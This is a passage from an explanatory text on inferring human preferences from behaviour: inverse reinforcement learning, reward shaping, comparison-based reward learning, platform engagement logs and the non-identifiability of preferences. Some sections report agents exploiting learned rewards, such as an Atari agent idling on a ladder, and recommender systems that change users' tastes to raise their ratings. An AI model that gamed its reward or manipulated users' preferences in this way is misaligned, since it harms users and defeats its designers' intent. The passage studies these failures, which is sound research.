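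Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing among the solutions. Their program maximises the total margin by which the observed actions beat the next best ones, with a cap on the size of each reward. It also subtracts a penalty, λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, to favour simple functions. In the museum, the margins add up to 3.8R₃ − 1.8R₂ − 2R₁. With a cap of 1 and no penalty, the program returns −1, −1 and 1 for rooms 1, 2 and 3. With λ = 3 it returns 0, 0 and 1, and with λ = 4 it returns 0 for every room. All three answers fit the visitor's actions perfectly, so whether the program infers that she dislikes room 1 depends on the analyst's choice of λ.

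### Bayesian inference over rewards

In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir assigned a probability to each possible reward function instead of searching for a single best one. The observer starts with a prior over reward functions, then multiplies each function's prior probability by the probability of the observed actions if that function were true. To calculate the probability of the actions, the observer needs a planner, which maps a reward function to a policy. For the planner, they used softmax choice over the long-run values of actions.

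Suppose an observer considers three hypotheses about the visitor equally likely: she likes room 3, she likes room 1, or she is indifferent. Liking a room means receiving a reward of 1 per minute in that room and 0 elsewhere. The observer sees her go right once in each room and assumes b = 1.

| Hypothesis | Right in room 1 | Right in room 2 | Right in room 3 | All three | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
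| Likes room 3 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.417 | 75% |
| Indifferent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 23% |
| Likes room 1 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.014 | 2% |

If she does the same on a second visit, the probability that she likes room 3 rises to 92%. The zero function is no longer a problem, because an indifferent visitor would wander, but this solution depends on the noise in the choice model. The observer still can't distinguish some functions. A visitor who gets 5, 5 and 6 from the three rooms behaves exactly like one who gets 0, 0 and 1, so the observer's relative confidence in those two functions stays at its prior value.

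### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the softmax idea to whole paths. They describe each path by features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them. The probability of a path ζ with feature totals f(ζ) is

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where θ holds the weights and Z(θ) adds up the top line over all possible paths. Many distributions over paths would match the average features of the observed behaviour. This one has the highest entropy, which means that it adds no preference between paths beyond what the match requires.

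The program fits θ by maximising the likelihood of the observed paths. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is the observed average of the features minus their expected value under the model.

We can do this by hand for the museum. Suppose each visit starts in room 1 and lasts three moves, and the only feature is how many moves end with the visitor in room 3. Of the eight possible move sequences, one has a feature value of 2, two have a value of 1 and five have a value of 0, so Z(θ) = e^(2θ) + 2e^θ + 5. The visitor's average over ten visits is 1.5. At θ = 0 the model's expected value is 0.5, so the gradient is 1 and the program raises θ. At θ = 1 the expected value is 1.13, so the gradient is 0.37. The gradient reaches zero at θ = ln 5, or about 1.61, where the model gives the direct route a probability of 25/40. Real problems have too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute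 the expected features by working backwards from the end of the path and then forwards from its start.

Softmax over actions can give different route probabilities from softmax over paths. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road, a driver who chooses action by action takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The path model gives each route a probability of one third.

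Ziebart and colleagues compared the path model and the action model on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. They tested predictions on 7,403 held-out trips. On average, the path model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for the action model and 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. So most of what the learned weights predicted could be predicted just by assuming that drivers wanted to arrive quickly.

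If a driver's reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the model's expected features match the observed ones, a program that follows the model is guaranteed to do as well as the driver by her own standards, whatever her true weights. But the fitted weights may be wrong. For example, if every motorway in the data is also the fastest road, no one can tell from the routes whether drivers like motorways or speed.

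The 2008 method was only approximate when actions have random outcomes, and Ziebart published a version for that case in 2010. Other researchers soon replaced the weighted sum with neural networks, which can represent far more reward functions. This helps when nobody knows the right features in advance, but it also lets more functions fit the same behaviour.

### Shaping

Some different reward functions produce the same behaviour however much of it we see. Take any bounded function Φ that gives a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from a state s to a state s′. Along a sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted additions are

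[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. Because γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term approaches 0 as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). If the task ends, Φ must be 0 in the final state. The total reward of every possible future from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount. The person's best policy stays the same, and so do her softmax choices, which depend only on differences in value. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such additions, which they called potential-based shaping, preserve optimal behaviour. Their aim was to help programs learn faster by rewarding progress.

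For the museum, let Φ be 10 in room 3 and 0 elsewhere. The original reward is 1 for every minute in room 3. The shaped reward is 9 for entering the room, 0 for staying and −9 for leaving. Visitors with these two rewards behave identically, although the first enjoys being in the room and the second enjoys arriving and would hate to leave.

### New environments and new discount factors

That cancellation doesn't depend on the museum's layout. If the rewards are given for steps between rooms, the same behaviour will be optimal under both functions in any other layout too, as long as γ stays the same.

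The ambiguity causes problems if the observer attaches the rewards to actions. In the old museum, going right in room 2 always led to room 3, so an observer could record 9 for that action. Suppose the door between those rooms then jams, and the museum opens a new one from room 1 to room 3. A visitor in room 2 who likes room 3 should go back and use the new door, which is worth 8.1 to her. But under the recorded function, she gets 9 every time she pushes the jammed door, or 90 in total if she does so forever. Her old behaviour was consistent with both functions because the action always had the same result in the old layout.

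A change in the discount factor can also break the equivalence. The worker described earlier can stay in a job worth 1 a year or spend a year retraining for one worth 2. With γ = 0.9, shaping can change her rewards to 18 for the year of retraining, 0 for each year in the new job and still 1 for each year in the old one. At γ = 0.9, retraining is better under both the original and the shaped rewards. At γ = 0.4, staying is better under the original rewards, but retraining is still better under the shaped ones.

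The same sensitivity can help an observer. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch worked out in 2021 what more data of this kind can settle. In a maximum-entropy model, the reward for an action must equal

r = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

where π(a|s) is the probability of the action, V is a value function and E averages over the next state. In one environment the observer can pick any V and find a reward to match, which leaves one free number per state. A second environment gives a second equation for the same reward. Cao and colleagues proved that if the two environments are different enough, or if the observer sees behaviour under two discount factors, only an added constant remains unknown. An experimenter can't easily change someone's patience, but can end the task after each step with a known probability. A 10% chance of stopping turns a γ of 0.9 into 0.81.

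All this assumes that the person's preferences stay the same across environments and that the planner is right.

### Inference with a named bias

If we know how someone departs from optimal planning, we can include that departure in our model of how they plan. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). They modelled people who may have false beliefs and may discount hyperbolically, so that a nearby reward can tempt them away from a plan. They used Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences, beliefs and discounting together.

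In one example, a man looking for lunch ends up at a doughnut shop. Another branch was closer to where he started, but this one is on the way to a vegetarian café. If he had wanted doughnuts all along, his route would have been a mistake. The model can explain the route by supposing that he set out for the café and gave in to temptation on the way. Similarly, if someone walks past a noodle bar, the model includes the possibility that she may not know it is open.

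Evans and colleagues also gave participants the same observations as the model. Like the model, the participants explained choices by systematic departures from optimal behaviour, and the results suggest that they allowed for those departures when inferring preferences. This supports the model as an account of how people interpret each other. It is weaker evidence that the inferred preferences are correct, because the study compared the model with other observers, not with a real chooser's known preferences.

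*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses a gym membership to show how a bias towards immediate rewards can make a person abandon her plan. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits one step after that has a reward of 30. Going home has a reward of 0. The person divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before she buys the membership, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers it to going home. After she buys it, exercising and then enjoying the benefits is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she prefers to go home.

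A naïve person doesn't foresee this change, so she buys the membership and never exercises, while a sophisticated person foresees it and doesn't buy. An observer who knows the two costs and that the person is naïve can infer from the purchase that she values the benefits at more than 27, and from her failure to exercise that she values them at less than 32. If she hadn't bought the membership, the observer would have needed to know which type she was, because a naïve person who doesn't buy values the benefits at less than 27, but a sophisticated one might value them at up to 32.

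With softmax noise added (b = 1), the naïve person buys a membership 73% of the time and, once she has bought one, exercises 27% of the time. An observer who knows the cost of exercise but wrongly assumes exponential discounting with γ = 0.9 will estimate the benefits at only 16.7 and conclude that she enjoys buying memberships, with a reward of +1 for each.

Even with the right planner, we may not be able to infer a person's rewards from her behaviour. Suppose a second naïve person has the same discounting but gets +1 from having the membership, −1 from exercising and nothing from the benefits. Like the first, she buys 73% of the time and exercises 27% of the time. If both women discounted consistently at γ = 0.9, both should buy the membership, but only the first should exercise. An adviser who wants to free them from their impatience therefore can't tell from their behaviour which of them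 to advise to exercise.

Skalse and Abate prove that this is almost unavoidable in tasks of limited length. In nearly every such environment, each reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The theorem covers naïve and sophisticated people, as well as those who stick to their first plan. The only exception is when the exponential discount factor matches the person's own discount over the first step. Shaping is harmless for a consistent discounter in the environment where we observed her, but for an inconsistent one the ambiguity matters even there if we want to correct the bias. The theorem doesn't rule out using other evidence, such as what people say or reliable prior knowledge that few people enjoy unused memberships.

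In 2022 Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan constructed small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward when the planner omits them. Rarely chosen actions can cause such errors. Under softmax choice with b = 1, an action that someone takes once in 1,000 times is 6.9 worse than the alternative, and one taken once in a million times is 13.8 worse. The inferred difference in value doubles even though the two frequencies differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. Hong and colleagues also identified conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the planner.

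### Comparisons between trajectories

An observer can show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better, instead of watching them act. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised this method in 2017 for training game-playing agents and simulated robots, and developers later used it to fine-tune language models. The standard choice model assumes people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, subject to softmax noise.

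In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubt that people judge clips by summing their rewards. Suppose a van is four steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip it moves two steps closer, and in the other it moves two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the standard model predicts an even split, but most people would surely prefer the first.

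Their alternative is regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results, it is

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)),

where V is the value of a state if everything goes as well as possible from there. For the first clip this is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. For the second it is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. With b = 1, the regret model predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time.

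The two models also differ in what an observer could learn from unlimited comparisons. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the standard model's predictions don't change. But each step of the van now earns 1 instead of costing 1, so its best policy is to drive around forever without arriving. Regret does change, because different actions are now optimal. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on regret always identify the set of optimal policies, using the fact that a clip has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal. An observer can therefore recover the right behaviour for that environment, but not a unique reward function.

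The two models were tested on 1,812 comparisons from 50 people recruited online, after excluding those who seemed not to understand the task. The clips showed a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid, earning 50 for reaching its destination and losing 50 for hitting a sheep. The average prediction error, on the same logarithmic scale as Centaur's, was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The two models' errors correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57% for the choices people made.

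Regret explained the answers better than summed reward did, but neither came close to explaining them fully. In training, both models led to nearly optimal driving when there were many comparisons, and regret did so more often when there were few. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without that batch.

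Participants had learned the rewards beforehand as amounts of money. This gave the researchers a true reward function to check against, but the experiment therefore tested how people judge progress towards a goal someone else has set. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less plausible in tasks they don't understand well. Because the van's moves had no random outcomes, the experiment couldn't test whether people would favour a sensible decision that turned out badly over a foolish one that turned out well.

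### Means mistaken for ends

If people take the future into account when they compare clips and the learner assumes they don't, the learned reward will include some of the value they expect after the clips end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. To help her, an assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

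Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. A standard learning algorithm then fits one reward to each state, using unlimited comparisons between single steps that start from the same state. They prove that, if the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. The learned reward therefore reflects how promising a state is rather than how good it is to be there.

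An environment with three states shows how badly this can go. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε. It then reaches an instrumental state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal has a large reward, M, but the agent always returns from there to the common state.

With ε = 1/15 and M = 20, the best policy is to always move on. An agent that does this spends an average of 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and earns (20 − 1)/17, or about 1.12, per step. The value of the instrumental state is 16.8 higher than that of the common state, and the value of the goal is 18.9 higher. If we use these values as rewards, always moving on earns about 2.1 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 16.8. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay there forever, with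 a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

The agent can get stuck even when the learned reward is only partly wrong. Suppose the learned reward is a mixture of the true reward and the value function, where β is the value function's share. In this example, the agent gets stuck once β is above about 0.13. The main theorem is that for any fixed positive β, however small, the agent will get stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

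Shaping can reward progress safely. If Φ is the value function, shaping turns the reward into the advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. An agent gains nothing by staying in a promising state, because failing to move on earns a negative reward. Using value itself as the reward removes that penalty. Marklund and colleagues cite 2024 work by Knox and others, which found that using the exact advantage as the reward preserves optimal behaviour, but that agents did poorly in several tasks when the learned reward only approximated it.

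The theorem about small mixtures applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever agents can't revisit rewarding states often but can linger in promising ones, but leave a general theorem to future work. They point to a 2018 experiment in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

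## Inferring what people want from platform logs

Online platforms record far more choices than any laboratory could collect, and their ranking algorithms use those records as evidence of what people want. A click might count as a preference for one post over the others on the screen, watch time as a measure of enjoyment, and a purchase as a sign that the product is worth at least its price to the buyer. Chatbot developers use a thumbs-up, or a choice between two answers, in much the same way. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a post for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025).

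### How logs differ from experiments

On a platform, an algorithm chooses which options people see, as the researcher does in an experiment. Users of X, formerly Twitter, write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The log therefore reflects the algorithm's choices as well as the user's. Suppose a feed shows someone 90 cooking videos and 10 gardening videos, and she clicks on 18 of the cooking videos and 4 of the gardening ones. The counts can mislead, because she clicked on more cooking videos but a larger share of the gardening ones (40% against 20%). The shares can mislead too, because the algorithm may have shown her only the ten best gardening videos and many mediocre cooking videos.

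Logs also often leave out the options a person didn't choose. Under softmax choice, the probability of a click depends on the utility of everything else the person could have done, including clicking on posts she scrolled past and closing the app. An analyst who doesn't know those options can't infer a utility from the click.

The recommender algorithm may also change the user's tastes. It can act on the same person for years and learn from tastes it helped to form, whereas a laboratory session lasts only an hour or so.

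### Two systems in one user

A party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps may want the host to refill it or to take it away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of platform users who don't always do what they want. In the model, each user has an impulsive system 1 and a deliberate system 2, and only system 2's preferences count as the user's own.

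Suppose a user is watching a stream of videos. Each is worth v on average to her system 2 while system 2 remains interested, and after each video it stays interested with probability q. To watch a video, she gives up W, the value of what she could be doing instead. With probability p, a video appeals to her system 1, and she then watches the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness.

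System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average, each with a net value of v − W. Once it has had enough, system 1 keeps her watching for another p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each of those costs her W. So, for a whole session:

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 foresees all this, and she doesn't open the app if the expected utility is negative. With v = 1.5 and W = 1, the formulas give:

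| p | q | Videos per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.8 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 0.8 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| 0 | 6/7 | 7 | 3.5 |

In the first three rows, sessions get longer as her utility falls. A platform that kept raising p would see sessions lengthen until p passed 5/7, when she would suddenly quit. The last row has the same session length as the third but seven times the utility, because the videos hold her deliberate interest for longer. The platform can't distinguish these two cases from session length alone.

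Moreish content can help her if the more tempting videos are also better. Suppose v = 1.5 + 0.8p. Her utility then rises from 2.5 at p = 0, where sessions average five videos, to a peak of 3.5 at p = 0.5, where they average six. It falls to zero at about p = 0.86, where they average nearly 11.

Engagement can mislead even when a user has no impulsive system 1. Suppose each video takes up time worth 1 to her. If one good tutorial is worth 4 to her and tells her everything she needs, she watches one video and gains 3. If each video in a padded series is worth 1.5 to her (v = 1.5) and leaves an 80% chance that she needs another (q = 0.8), she watches five videos on average and gains 2.5.

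A platform can also look for longer sessions combined with fewer visits, which suggest moreish content because System 2 decides whether to open the app. A tendency to leave as soon as the app suggests a break is another sign. Kleinberg and colleagues also propose short surveys after sessions, to check whether longer ones leave people more or less satisfied. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how much real content is moreish.

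### A hidden value behind several behaviours

Platforms record many behaviours besides session length. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treats whether a user values an item as a hidden yes-or-no variable and each behaviour as a noisy indicator of it. The paper applies this model to notifications that Twitter's algorithm sent to millions of users. Users could open a notification, reply, retweet and so on, or press a button marked "See less often".

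The model uses the button to define the hidden variable, assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value. Suppose half of all notifications are unwanted and people press the button on 2.5% of the total, which is 5% of the unwanted ones. If they press it on 0.5% of the notifications they retweet, and the 5% rate holds for the unwanted ones among these, then 10% of the retweeted notifications were unwanted and 90% were valued.

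This calculation also assumes that people are equally likely to press the button on any unwanted notification, whatever else they did with it. But people often click on a notification to find out whether they want it. Suppose they press the button on 3.5% of the notifications they click on. At the 5% rate, 70% of clicked notifications would be unwanted, and a click would count as evidence of dislike. If people who have clicked on an unwanted notification press the button 10% of the time, only 35% would be unwanted. Including a link between clicking and pressing the button had a similar effect with the real data, raising the model's estimate of the chance that a clicked notification was valued from 32% to 65%.

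The improved model gave a 77% chance if the user watched a video, 93% if she replied and 95% if she stayed for more than 12 seconds. These numbers depend on further assumptions. Milli, Belli and Hardt estimated how often people click on things they don't want by using notifications that Twitter had sent at random and assuming that users valued none of them. They describe this step as a heuristic that needs care.

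"From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" judges its model by whether the ordering of behaviours looks sensible, and leaves comparison with surveys as a further check. One weakness is that the model will count someone who replies in anger as satisfied if she never presses "See less often".

### Checking logs against what users say

For their 2025 audit, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked Twitter users directly what they wanted to see. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. The users then saw all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

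Users rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but rated its choices of political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's posts also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. Twitter had already found in internal tests that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm is on. For political posts, then, time spent and stated preference conflict, and across all posts engagement seems to be a weak guide to what users say they want.

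The audit also simulated a feed made of the ten posts each user rated highest. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility, mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side and attacks on the user's own. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So people may want a bias towards their own side on reflection as well as on impulse. The ten posts were chosen from only about 20 per user, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

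Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with people's broader values. In autumn 2024, 715 American users of X rated their own values from a standard list of 19, including tradition and caring, and a language model labelled the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts users followed matched their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted from those posts correlated negatively with the users' own values, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

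Replies may be part of the reason. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but for replies the correlations were −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. X's algorithm reportedly gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so someone who argues with posts she hates may receive more of them. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. The near-zero correlations are still a reason to doubt the 93% that the notification model gave to replies, although agreeing with a post's values is different from being glad to have seen it.

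### Choices people make in advance

People can easily say in a survey that they want to use an app less, so the answer might not mean much. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) had about 2,000 American adults install an app that recorded their phone use, and let a random group act on such a wish by setting daily time limits in the app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so people usually couldn't override it on the spot. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

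Of the participants who could set limits, 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them to the end, though nobody paid them to do so. Access to the limits cut use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. An analyst who inferred utility from screen time would have counted those 22 minutes as time people wanted to spend.

A separate random group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a model and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of use, because extra use today also raises the desire to use the apps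 later.

The 22-minute reduction is more reliable than the 31% estimate, which depends on assumptions about how demand and habits work. Both come from volunteers early in the coronavirus pandemic, who had followed instructions in the surveys to set limits that matched their ideal screen time. The payments raised scores on an index of well-being, mainly through better concentration, but had no statistically significant effect on happiness or life satisfaction.

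### Users who would pay for a platform to disappear

Someone can use a platform with perfect self-control and still wish it didn't exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) studied this with more than 1,000 American college students. It used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure to get the students' honest prices for deactivating their accounts for four weeks.

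Users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if everyone else stayed. The researchers then told users that they would deactivate the accounts of all participating students at their university if two-thirds of the students there signed up. Users wanted less to leave if the others were also being paid to leave, an average of $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram. To have everyone's accounts deactivated, including their own, they were willing to pay an average of $24 for TikTok and $6 for Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay something for this.

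The average student who uses TikTok values using it $55 more than being left out while her fellow students use it, but $24 less than a situation where none of them, including her, use it. Being left out is therefore $79 worse for her than nobody using it. Her log correctly shows that she prefers using TikTok to being left out, but it can't show how she ranks nobody using it, because she never has that choice.

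A general dislike of technology doesn't seem to explain the result, since users of map apps still wanted to be paid to accept everyone losing access. But only 57% of people who started the TikTok survey and 46% who started the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and other users may feel differently. On average, participants thought there was about a 45% chance that the Instagram deactivation would happen. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so doubts about the deactivation probably didn't cause the result.

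### Pooling ratings from different people

Developers often fit a single model to chatbot ratings from many people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but doesn't appear in the training data, such as the rater's values or an allergy. They proved that standard methods combine ratings across hidden contexts according to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

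Suppose a chatbot can answer a request for a snack recipe with oat biscuits, peanut biscuits or rice cakes. The raters form three groups:

| Share of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40%, who love oats | oat, peanut, rice |
| 15%, who are allergic to peanuts | oat, rice, peanut |
| 45%, who love peanuts | peanut, rice, oat |

Oat biscuits beat each alternative in 55% of comparisons, which gives them 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 points per rater. Peanut biscuits beat oat biscuits 45% of the time and rice cakes 85% of the time, for a total of 1.30. Rice cakes get 0.60. Peanut biscuits therefore win the Borda count, even though most raters prefer oat biscuits and peanut biscuits could put 15% of raters in hospital.

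A softmax model fitted to these comparisons gives the same order. If raters compare every pair equally often, fitting adjusts the scores until each recipe's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A recipe with more wins therefore needs a higher score. The fitted model wrongly predicts that raters will usually choose peanut biscuits over oat biscuits. If the developer had left rice cakes out of the data, the model would have scored oat biscuits higher.

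The rule also gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the model. If the oat lovers claim to like peanut biscuits least, the peanut total falls to 0.90, rice cakes rise to 1.00 and oat biscuits win with 1.10.

The proposed remedy is to estimate a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. The developer could see from a wide spread for the peanut recipe that something unrecorded matters, though the spread wouldn't show whether the person asking has an allergy. A chatbot could then rank answers cautiously, by the low end of each distribution. In tests on language models, this method detected hidden context and made the models significantly less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

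### Preferences that the system changes

All these methods assume that the person's preferences don't change during measurement. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) drops this assumption. It extends the Markov decision process so that the reward function R_θ depends on θ, the person's current preferences, and the AI system's actions can change θ. The same event can then have a different reward after θ changes.

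Suppose a user initially gives documentaries 5 points a week and celebrity gossip 1. If the system shows her nothing but gossip for ten weeks, her tastes change, and she then gives gossip 8 and documentaries 2. Over a year, the two policies score as follows:

| How we score the year | Documentaries | Gossip |
|---|---|---|
| By her preferences at the time | 260 | 346 |
| By her original preferences | 260 | 52 |
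| By the preferences gossip would give her | 104 | 416 |

A system that maximises her ratings over the year will choose gossip, and so change her tastes, even if nobody designed it to manipulate her. Scoring by her original preferences would prevent this, but would also penalise a music app that gradually led her to love opera. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what such a system should aim for, and find that each either can permit undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical.

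It is also hard to tell from a log whether a recommender system has changed a user's tastes. If her ratings for gossip rise from 1 to 8, the system may have changed what she likes, or it may have gradually learned which gossip she had always liked. Researchers can help distinguish these cases by randomly giving similar people different recommendations and then measuring what they want outside the feed.

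Researchers have tried this with political videos on YouTube. In three of the experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, participants began with a randomly assigned video, then chose what to watch next from altered recommendations until they had watched five videos. The alterations changed what people watched and for how long, but had little effect on their political attitudes. The lasting effects of the phone-use payments suggest that habits shift more easily than political attitudes, although those effects built up over weeks and the YouTube participants watched only a few videos. The YouTube experiments don't address long-term exposure or people who are unusually easy to influence.

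## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

The methods described so far all assume a model of how people turn what they want into what they do, such as softmax choice, prospect theory or hyperbolic discounting. If the model is wrong, the inferred utilities will be wrong too, so it would be better to infer both the model and the utilities from the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer both, even if an observer knows all of a person's behaviour.

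### One policy, many explanations

A person's planner p, which contains all her rationality and biases, maps her reward function R to her policy π, so p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call any pair (p, R) that satisfies this equation a decomposition of π. They assume that the observer already knows π and the environment perfectly, so the observer can learn nothing more by watching her.

Suppose a woman always takes cake over salad. At least three decompositions fit:

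| Reading | Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | Picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Perfectly irrational cake-hater | Picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Creature of habit | Picks cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

A friend who wants to help should bring her cake if she loves it and salad if she hates cake, but all three readings predict the same lunches however long the friend watches. Changing the menu doesn't help. If she takes cake over fruit and fruit over salad, the cake-hater reading still fits if fruit has a reward of −0.5. This ambiguity is therefore worse than the kind that remains when the planner is known, which an observer can often reduce by watching the person in other environments.

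Asking her whether she likes cake doesn't settle the question either, because her policy includes what she says. If she were perfectly irrational, hated cake and wanted her friends to know it, she would tell them that she loves it.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function. It rules out only the planners that cannot produce π from any reward function.

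Theorems of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems because they show that learning is impossible without assumptions about what there is to learn. For a Bayesian observer, the missing assumption is a prior over planners. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p),

which has no value until the observer decides how probable each planner is. If she starts out thinking that a cake-lover is 99 times as probable as a cake-hater, she will still think so after a thousand lunches.

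*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) states a similar result in terms of errors. Suppose a program must choose a meal for the woman from her record alone, and it serves cake with probability q. It is right with probability q if she is a cake-lover and 1 − q if she is a cake-hater, so in at least one case it is right no more than half the time. A longer record of the same kind doesn't change this. The bound applies to the worse case, so a program could still do well given good independent evidence that cake-lovers are more likely.

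If the reward for each meal can be anything from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret (shortfall from the best policy) from one meal is 2. This happens, for example, when someone is served salad worth −1 but would have got 1 from cake. Always serving salad and always serving cake both risk a regret of 2. Choosing by coin flip lowers the worst-case expected regret to 1, and no other rule does better.

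Tom Everitt and colleagues proved the general version in 2017. If every reward function is possible, then for every policy π

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Suppose the true reward function could be either R or −R. Let M be the largest possible regret, and let π′ be a policy with regret M under R. Under R, the regret of any policy π is the gap in expected reward between the best policy and π. Under −R, its regret is at least the gap between π and π′. The two gaps, both measured by R, add up to M, so π has a regret of at least M/2 under one of the two reward functions.

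### Why simplicity doesn't solve it

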